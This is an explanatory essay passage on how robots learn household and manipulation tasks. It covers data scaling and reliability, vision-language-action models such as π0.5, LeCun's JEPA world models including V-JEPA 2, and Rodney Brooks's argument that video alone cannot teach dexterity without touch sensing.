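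A 90% success rate is impressive in a laboratory and useless for carrying someone's dinner plates. Power laws make the remaining failures expensive. Suppose the failure rate falls with the square root of the number of environments N:

failure rate = k / √N

If the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of environments, cutting failures from 10% to 0.1% takes 10,000 times as many environments. The square root is only an illustration, but with any similar curve, reliability is much harder to achieve than a good demonstration.

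Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that its next model, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, although it still made mistakes. The training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in around 100 homes, and most of the rest came from other kinds of robot, from laboratories and from the web. As the number of homes in training grew, the model's performance in a new home approached that of a model trained in that home. The company scored partial progress through each chore, so these results aren't directly comparable with Lin's success rates.

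In November 2025 another start-up, Generalist AI, announced GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects. It said that prediction error fell along a power law as the data grew. This gives some support to the explanation based on data, but the company was reporting on its own model, and a lower error in predicting actions doesn't guarantee that a robot can complete a task such as washing a dish.

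At 16 waking hours a day, 270,000 hours is about 46 years of human life. People learn to clear a table with far less practice, so either they learn much more from each hour than the machines do, as with language, or they get something from it that the recordings leave out.

Long chores are harder for robots than short ones. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which has 50 household tasks in a realistic simulator, the winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks. Robots may improve faster if they learn from their own attempts. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, which learns from practice and human corrections as well as demonstrations. A second network estimates how well an attempt is going, so that training can favour actions that turned out better than expected. With this training, the robot completed some of the hardest tasks more than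 twice as often in a given time and failed about half as often.

That method belongs to reinforcement learning, which psychology helped to start, but it did not require any recent finding about brains. Practising in the world clearly helped the robot, but the techniques behind it came almost entirely from language models, image generators and earlier robotics. Embodiment can therefore matter a great deal for AI even when neuroscience contributes very little.

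Household robots have not yet arrived. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning from human operators or in simulators, and that experts disagree widely about how long this will last. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the problem was a few years from being solved.

### World models and V-JEPA 2

A vision-language-action model mostly reproduces what a demonstrator would have done. A robot with an action-conditioned world model can instead predict the result of several possible actions and choose the best. Yann LeCun was already arguing for this approach at Meta, which he left in late 2025 to found a company that works on world models.

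His case, set out in a 2022 position paper, starts with planning. People can handle a new situation because they can imagine the results of their actions, and he thinks a system that only predicts the next word has no good way to do this. He also thinks predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful. Nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, and a robot crossing a garden doesn't need to. He therefore proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next.

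Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, follows this plan. An encoder E turns video into lists of numbers. During the first stage of training, software hides parts of a video, and a predictor P tries to work out the encoder's summary of the hidden parts from the visible ones:

loss = | P(E(visible parts)) − E′(hidden parts) |

The network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every video the same summary, but the summaries would then be worthless. To discourage this, Meta made E′ a slowly updated copy of the encoder and did not pass the error signal back through it. Meta trained this stage on more than a million hours of internet video, without any information about actions.

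In the second stage, Meta froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. This one receives the current summary z and an action a and predicts the next summary. To reach a goal, the robot gets a picture of the finished result and looks for the action that minimises

| P(z, a) − z_goal |

In a toy version, suppose z is a single number, now 2, the goal is 5, and the model has learned that an action a adds 0.9a to z. The model predicts that actions of 1, 2 and 4 would bring z to 2.9, 3.8 and 5.6. Because 5.6 is closest to the goal, the software tries more actions near 4 in the model and soon finds 3.3, which gives 4.97. The robot carries out that action, looks again and makes a new plan.

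Meta tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. An older model that copied demonstrations succeeded in 15% and 10%, but stronger models of that kind already existed. Meta's robot needed pictures of the intermediate stages, took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and was sensitive to the camera's position. When it only had to grasp the box, it succeeded in 25% of trials.

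Two later models address some of these weaknesses. V-JEPA 2.1, from March 2026, also trains on the visible parts of the video, so its summaries better record where things are. Its developers reported that grasping success rose by 20 percentage points. In the same month, LeCun and others described LeWorldModel, a network with only about 15 million weights that learns directly from pixels. It keeps its summaries from becoming useless by forcing them to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, and it can plan up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained encoders. It was tested mostly on simple simulated tasks, so these results don't show that it could handle tasks in a real kitchen.

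World models also have trouble with longer tasks, because to look ten steps ahead they must predict from their own earlier predictions, and small errors build up. LeCun's criticism of language models is also weaker than it was in 2022, because current ones can write out several possible plans, run programs and check the results before they answer. His argument remains stronger for physical work, because those abilities aren't the same as predicting how a wet glass will slip.

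Zador and colleagues say that infants learn first by watching, then by noticing the effects of their own actions, and later by experimenting, and that this sequence fits LeCun's proposal. Meta's two training stages for V-JEPA 2 follow the first part of the sequence, but that doesn't show that the design came from neuroscience. Meta also had a practical reason, since there is far more video on the internet than video labelled with a robot's actions, and hiding part of the input and predicting it was already a standard way to train language models. Nobody has shown that the order infants follow is better than another order with the same data, although researchers could test this by training one model in stages and another on everything at once.

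### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

Most of these robots learn mainly from camera images. In September 2025 Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this will not teach a machine to use its hands. He was responding in particular to Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids on video of people doing chores.

Brooks's first piece of evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can see as well as before, but she fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long. According to research Brooks cites, the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady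 pressure, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. People can hold an egg and a stone in the same posture with very different forces, so a robot that copies only the posture may break the egg.

Brooks also argues that earlier successes credited to learning from raw data depended on structure that engineers had built in. Speech recognition started with sound already divided into frequency bands, image recognition used convolutional networks, and language models received text already cut into tokens. People had long experience of recording and transmitting sound, images and text in forms suited to human senses, but nobody has a comparable way to store touch and play it back. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

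This part of his argument is less convincing. Transformers can now recognise images without convolution, and some speech systems learn from the raw sound wave. Built-in structure helped when data was scarce and became less necessary later, as Gokce and Schrimpf found with vision models. The same could happen with touch, but only if the robot has sensors that record it, because training cannot recover a force that had no effect on the data.

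The match experiment is also limited, because the woman had learned to light matches with normal fingertips, and a machine that never had touch might learn other methods. One reader pointed Brooks to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. He replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that no camera can help someone find an object inside a bag. Brooks isn't neutral, because his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but his objection would be hard to overcome with more video.

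Companies have started to add a sense of touch to their robots. Figure's next humanoid, announced a few weeks after Brooks's essay, has fingertip sensors that the company says can detect the weight of 3 grams. Brooks points to a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a better way to gather data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own, and controls the robot hand by moving their fingers. The robot hand's sensors record each touch while the person feels some of the force at the joints.

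Neuroscience offers engineers specific guidance on touch sensing. Johansson's work shows that people detect slip through fast vibrations, which a sensor that reports only the average pressure ten times a second would miss. The finding concerns skin and nerve endings more than the brain, and engineers can use it to decide what a robot should measure, but not how it should learn from those measurements. Researchers could easily test whether the touch signals help enough to matter by training two copies of the same robot on the same demonstrations, giving only one of them the signals, and having both try to light a match.
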